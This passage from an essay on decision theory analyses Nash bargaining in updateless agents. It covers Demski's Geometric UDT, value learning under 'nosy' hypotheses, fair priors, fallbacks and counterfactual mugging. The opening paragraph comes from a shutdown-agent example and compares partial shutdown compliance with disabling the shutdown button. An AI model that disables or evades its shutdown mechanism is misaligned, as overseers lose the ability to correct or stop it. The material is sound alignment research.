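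Another difference is that the model multiplies the two utilities in each circumstance and then averages, while the rule for joint policies averages each party's utility first and then multiplies. When k is 1 and the button is as likely to be pressed as not, averaging first is worse at ensuring compliance. If the agent can randomise, its best policy after a press is to shut down with probability only 5/6, which makes the product about 0.504 instead of 0.5. Disabling the button still gives 0.7.

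## Bargaining between hypotheses about one agent's values

The designers of the shutdown agent knew both of its goals. Suppose instead that people want a machine to pursue what they value, but can't write down exactly what that is. They could give it several hypotheses about their values and let it learn which one is true by observing people. This is called value learning, and it seems to conflict with updateless choice. An updateless machine picks its whole policy under its prior, so evidence about what people value might not affect what it does.

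Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) treats this conflict as a bargaining problem between the hypotheses. The machine chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains. Demski uses the Nash solution mostly out of habit and is open to others. He offers the proposal as a concrete version of the open-minded updatelessness described earlier.

### Puppies and rainbows

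In his example, people value either only rainbows or only puppies, with even odds. Call the two possibilities rainbow-world and puppy-world. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 in rainbow-world. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 in puppy-world, because puppies are harder to make. The good that people don't value is worth nothing. The machine can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting, so it has four policies to choose from, with these expected values under the prior:

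| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to follow the evidence, which gives an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. An updateless machine therefore learns what people value, and the conflict disappears.

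In the second column, the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows equally in puppy-world and rainbow-world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if that hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, for an average of 100. An updateless machine makes rainbows even after it has seen that people value only puppies.

Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. They can make the machine ignore the evidence even if they don't count both worlds equally. Suppose each hypothesis gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own. In puppy-world, making puppies adds ½ × 90 to the expected value under the prior, and making rainbows adds ½ × 100k, so the machine ignores the evidence if k is above 0.9. This threshold falls to 0.3 if the rainbow hypothesis starts with a probability of 3/4, and to 0.1 if it starts at 9/10.

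Demski argues that the value of what happens in puppy-world can depend on rainbow-world, even though only one of them is real, because one world can contain information about another. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, including what the machine would have made there, and a utility function can take the result into account. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations to them. A being like Omega could even create or destroy puppies in puppy-world according to what the machine would have done in rainbow-world, and then even a utility function that only counts puppies in puppy-world would depend on rainbow-world.

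The builders could give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. That seems right, since most people who oppose torture would also oppose it in a world whose inhabitants had come to approve of it.

### What the machine falls back on

Demski's rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

∏_i (E[u | H_i, π] − E[u | H_i, π_b]),

where H_i is one of the hypotheses and π_b is the fallback policy. For π_b he uses whatever an updateful machine would do. In the example, an updateful machine makes rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world. If both hypotheses count the two worlds equally, this is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, so the disagreement point is (100, 90).

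Demski's fallback differs from the never-agreed baseline because it assumes that people have built a machine, which is learning about them and acting on what it learns. If Ana and Ben had never agreed, each would still have had a farm, but hypotheses have nothing of their own to go back to. If nobody had built the machine, there would be no rainbows or puppies beyond what people could make for themselves, and the disagreement point would be close to (0, 0).

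He chooses this fallback because it guarantees that, under every hypothesis, the updateless machine has at least as high an expected value as an updateful machine would have had. This guarantee is useful to someone deciding which of the two to build. The fallback also combines two uses of information that were easy to confuse in the farm examples. The updateful machine acts on what it has observed, but the rule uses the expected value of its behaviour calculated in advance, separately under each hypothesis.

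Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also have to choose a disagreement point for bargaining between moral theories. They see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so they look for a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and a "random dictator". The random dictator is a lottery that selects each theory with a probability equal to the person's credence in it, then takes the option that theory ranks highest.

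A random dictator can be chosen without using the evidence. Suppose again that both hypotheses count the two worlds equally, but the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 3/4. The random dictator makes rainbows in both worlds with probability 3/4 and puppies in both worlds otherwise, which gives (150, 45). The updateful fallback still gives (100, 90), because the machine's observations settle which hypothesis is correct, whatever the prior was. No policy improves on either point under both hypotheses, so the bargain ends at whichever point the builders choose as the fallback.

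However, the updateful fallback protects a hypothesis only as far as the evidence supports it. Suppose the machine could learn nothing about people and the odds were even. An updateful machine that maximised expected utility would make rainbows in both worlds, giving (200, 0). Again no policy is better under both hypotheses, so the Nash rule would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Demski's claim that his rule can't completely ignore any hypothesis therefore holds only if the fallback doesn't ignore it either. He also mentions a different updateful machine, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and acts on it (Thompson sampling). Without evidence, that machine would give (100, 90).

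### When there is something to trade

With (100, 90) as the disagreement point, the original example leaves nothing to bargain over. If the machine fills x of the two worlds with rainbows and the rest with puppies, the outcome is worth 100x under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − x) under the puppy hypothesis. The fallback has x = 1. A larger x is worse under the puppy hypothesis and a smaller x is worse under the rainbow hypothesis, so the fallback is already Pareto-optimal.

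The machine therefore doesn't make rainbows everywhere, but this is due to the fallback, since maximising the product added nothing. The rule doesn't even require the machine to follow the evidence. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world also gives (100, 90), and hypotheses that count both worlds equally give no reason to prefer either arrangement.

The Nash rule matters when each world's good is easier to make in the other world. Suppose, in a variation on Demski's example, that puppies are so easy to make in rainbow-world that filling it with them is worth 180 under the puppy hypothesis. Likewise, filling puppy-world with rainbows is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis. The other values stay the same.

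| Policy | Worth under the rainbow hypothesis | Worth under the puppy hypothesis | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
| Make what people don't value | 200 | 180 | 100 and 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 200 and −90 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | −100 and 180 |

The Nash solution is the second row. Its product is 100 × 90 = 9,000, and no mixture of the policies has a larger product. It doubles the value of the outcome under both hypotheses. But if people really value rainbows, they will live in a universe full of puppies. Their consolation, like that of someone who has paid Omega, is that the machine would have made rainbows in puppy-world.

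At even odds, an ordinary updateless machine would make this exchange too, because the exchange has an expected value of 190 and always making rainbows has only 150. If the rainbow hypothesis instead has a probability of 3/4, always making rainbows is worth 225 and the exchange is worth 195, so the ordinary machine always makes rainbows, which has no value under the puppy hypothesis. Demski's basic rule still selects the exchange.

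### The fair prior

The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises some weighted sum of the values under the different hypotheses. We can scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Demski calls these probabilities the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which contains the probabilities the builders actually assign. The machine still maximises expected utility updatelessly, but it uses the fair prior to choose its policy.

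In the last example, the gains are 100 and 90, so the bargaining weights are 1/100 and 1/90. Scaled to add up to 1, they give the rainbow hypothesis 9/19, or about 47 per cent. If the builders' honest probability for it was 75 per cent, the machine acts as though it had started with a slightly higher probability for puppies instead. Demski accepts this because a machine with the honest prior may completely ignore the true hypothesis about human values, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

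The fair prior depends on the units in which we measure value, so it isn't an estimate of anything. If we halve the scale for value under the rainbow hypothesis, its fair probability rises from 47 to 64 per cent without changing what the machine does. With the honest prior, the same rescaling leaves the probabilities fixed but can change the machine's behaviour. In the original nosy example, halving the value of rainbows would make it best to produce puppies everywhere. The ordinary updateless machine therefore relies on comparing units of value between the hypotheses, and the Nash rule doesn't.

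Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list the need for such comparisons among the main criticisms of maximising expected value across moral theories. Defenders of that approach can derive a common scale from the structure of each theory, for example by setting each theory's worst available outcome at 0 and its best at 1. On that scale, every policy that fills both worlds in the nosy example has an expected value of ½, so always making rainbows no longer has an advantage. In the published version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop their tentative preference for maximising expected value and call it an open question whether bargaining is better than maximising expected value with structural comparisons.

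Demski thinks the same method works for uncertainty about which prior is correct. When a commenter asks whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he agrees that the two are hard to separate. He says that the probability an updateless agent assigns to a possible branch partly measures how much the agent cares about what happens in it.

### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

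One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thinks the ordinary updateless machine gets the nosy example right. The commenter argues that if the values in each hypothesis don't depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski replies that it depends on what the even odds represent. If people really care half about rainbows and half about puppies, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. But the odds may describe uncertainty about values that people already have and can't yet state. In that case a machine that maximises those values is best for them, and he thinks his rule approximates this if the machine is good at learning them.

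The commenter answers that nosiness removes the distinction. If people value puppies, they want puppies in rainbow-world too, and if they value rainbows, they want rainbows in puppy-world too. Someone unsure which kind of person they are can still calculate that rainbows everywhere are worth 100 and following the evidence is worth 95. Demski comes to accept that the usual argument for tying the machine to the evidence assumes that the hypotheses aren't nosy.

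He keeps a different argument, that people should prefer a policy they know is better by their true values, whatever those are, even if another has a higher expected value by their present estimate. He compares this to a statistician who assumes a population has a true frequency and wants a method that is reliable whatever that frequency is.

In the nosy example, though, whether his rule is better depends on people's true values. If they value rainbows in both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 to them, and his rule gives them 100. Following the evidence can be worse unless we count only the world people live in, which again assumes that their values aren't nosy. The rule does guarantee that people do at least as well as with an updateful machine. Here it also ensures that they get at least 90, where the ordinary updateless machine might give them 0.

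That is a form of insurance, and people might reasonably want it when a mistake about their own values would be catastrophic and permanent. But maximizing expected value doesn't justify this caution, so it needs another defence. Demski mentions one possibility, that uncertainty about values is too deep for exact probabilities, but says this isn't the argument he has been making.

Two other suggestions in the discussion would change how the builders describe the problem. The first commenter suspects that people don't have a fixed but unknown goal, but want to follow a good process for working out what to value. On this view, a properly built machine would follow that process instead of averaging over hypotheses. Another commenter proposes telling the machine to make its own output match the values it observes, without trying to make every possible world match them. This amounts to making each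 hypothesis count only its own world, which restores value learning but gives the machine the wrong values if human values really are nosy.

### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

Suppose the builders add two more hypotheses to the example with gains from trade. Under one, painting the Moon green would be good, and under the other, it would be equally bad. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so no acceptable policy has a gain above zero under either. The exchange of puppies and rainbows now has a product of 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the fallback. The rule no longer gives the machine any reason to make the exchange, even though the exchange would not be worse than the fallback under any of the four hypotheses.

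A commenter asks whether one pair of conflicting hypotheses is enough to make the rule fail, and Demski answers that it is, unless he has made an error. He says his rule can probably be improved here. An obvious improvement is to set aside the hypotheses that can't gain, maximise the product of the other gains, and require only that no hypothesis falls below its fallback. This handles the Moon example, because the exchange doesn't affect the Moon.

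The repair works less well when the opposition concerns the goods themselves. Suppose the extra hypothesis gives each puppy the negative of its value under the puppy hypothesis. (For simplicity, ignore what the machine would do in the extra hypothesis's own world.) Puppies must now stay at their fallback value of 90. Under the repaired rule, the machine makes rainbows throughout puppy-world and in half of rainbow-world, for a result of (250, 90), so only the rainbow hypothesis gains from the exchange. This happens however improbable the extra hypothesis is, because the requirement that no gain be negative lets every hypothesis in the prior block any outcome it ranks below the fallback.

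In the most extreme case, every hypothesis has an exact opposite. Every change then makes the outcome worse under some hypothesis, so every policy is Pareto-optimal and the machine never leaves its fallback. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests that the policy might have to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition. A hypothesis left outside it would have no protection, even if the machine later found strong evidence that it was true.

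### Dividing a prior into hypotheses

A prior has no built-in division into parties, whereas Ana and Ben are two people however we describe them. To reduce the effect of how we divide the prior, Demski suggests raising each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability. Splitting a hypothesis into identical copies then doesn't change the result, as with the two selves that shared Ana's weight.

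If the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 3/4, the exchange of puppies and rainbows shifts slightly in its favour. The machine makes rainbows in an eighth of rainbow-world, and the result is (212.5, 157.5) instead of (200, 180). The fair prior gives rainbows about 64 per cent. Under this version, the probability may count twice, since a more probable hypothesis can also have a better fallback. It counts only once in this example because the machine's observations are conclusive and the fallback doesn't depend on the prior.

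The powers don't help when a hypothesis is divided into pieces that favor different policies, as can happen in counterfactual mugging. If a single hypothesis covers both results of Omega's coin toss, paying raises its expected value by $4,950, so the machine pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the updateful fallback is to refuse. Paying would lose $100 under the tails hypothesis, and the rule excludes any policy that does worse than the fallback under any hypothesis, so the machine refuses. Someone who adopts Demski's rule because they think it right to pay Omega must therefore avoid dividing the prior by the result of the toss.

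The fallback matters here as well. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, discusses a mugging that Omega repeats, using the same coin toss each time. In a small illustration, you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times. You maximise the product of what you would finish with after heads and after tails, measured from a fallback of nothing in either case. If you pay k times, the product is

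(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k).

The Nash product is largest when you pay twice, which leaves you with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails. If the fallback were the updateful one, in which you keep the $500, you would never pay. If one hypothesis covered both coin results and you valued money in proportion to its amount, you would pay all five times.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* raises two further problems with the formula, the first of which is mistaken. The commenter argues that less probable hypotheses get more weight when the gains are below 1, because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result. But a hypothesis's influence depends on how much the product rises when its gain rises by 1 per cent. That increase is about 0.75 per cent for a power of 3/4 and 0.25 per cent for a power of 1/4, however large or small the gains are.

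The other problem is that Demski's formula leaves out the condition that no gain be negative. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula can favor a policy that is worse than no agreement under two of the hypotheses. Anyone building such a machine would have to add the condition.
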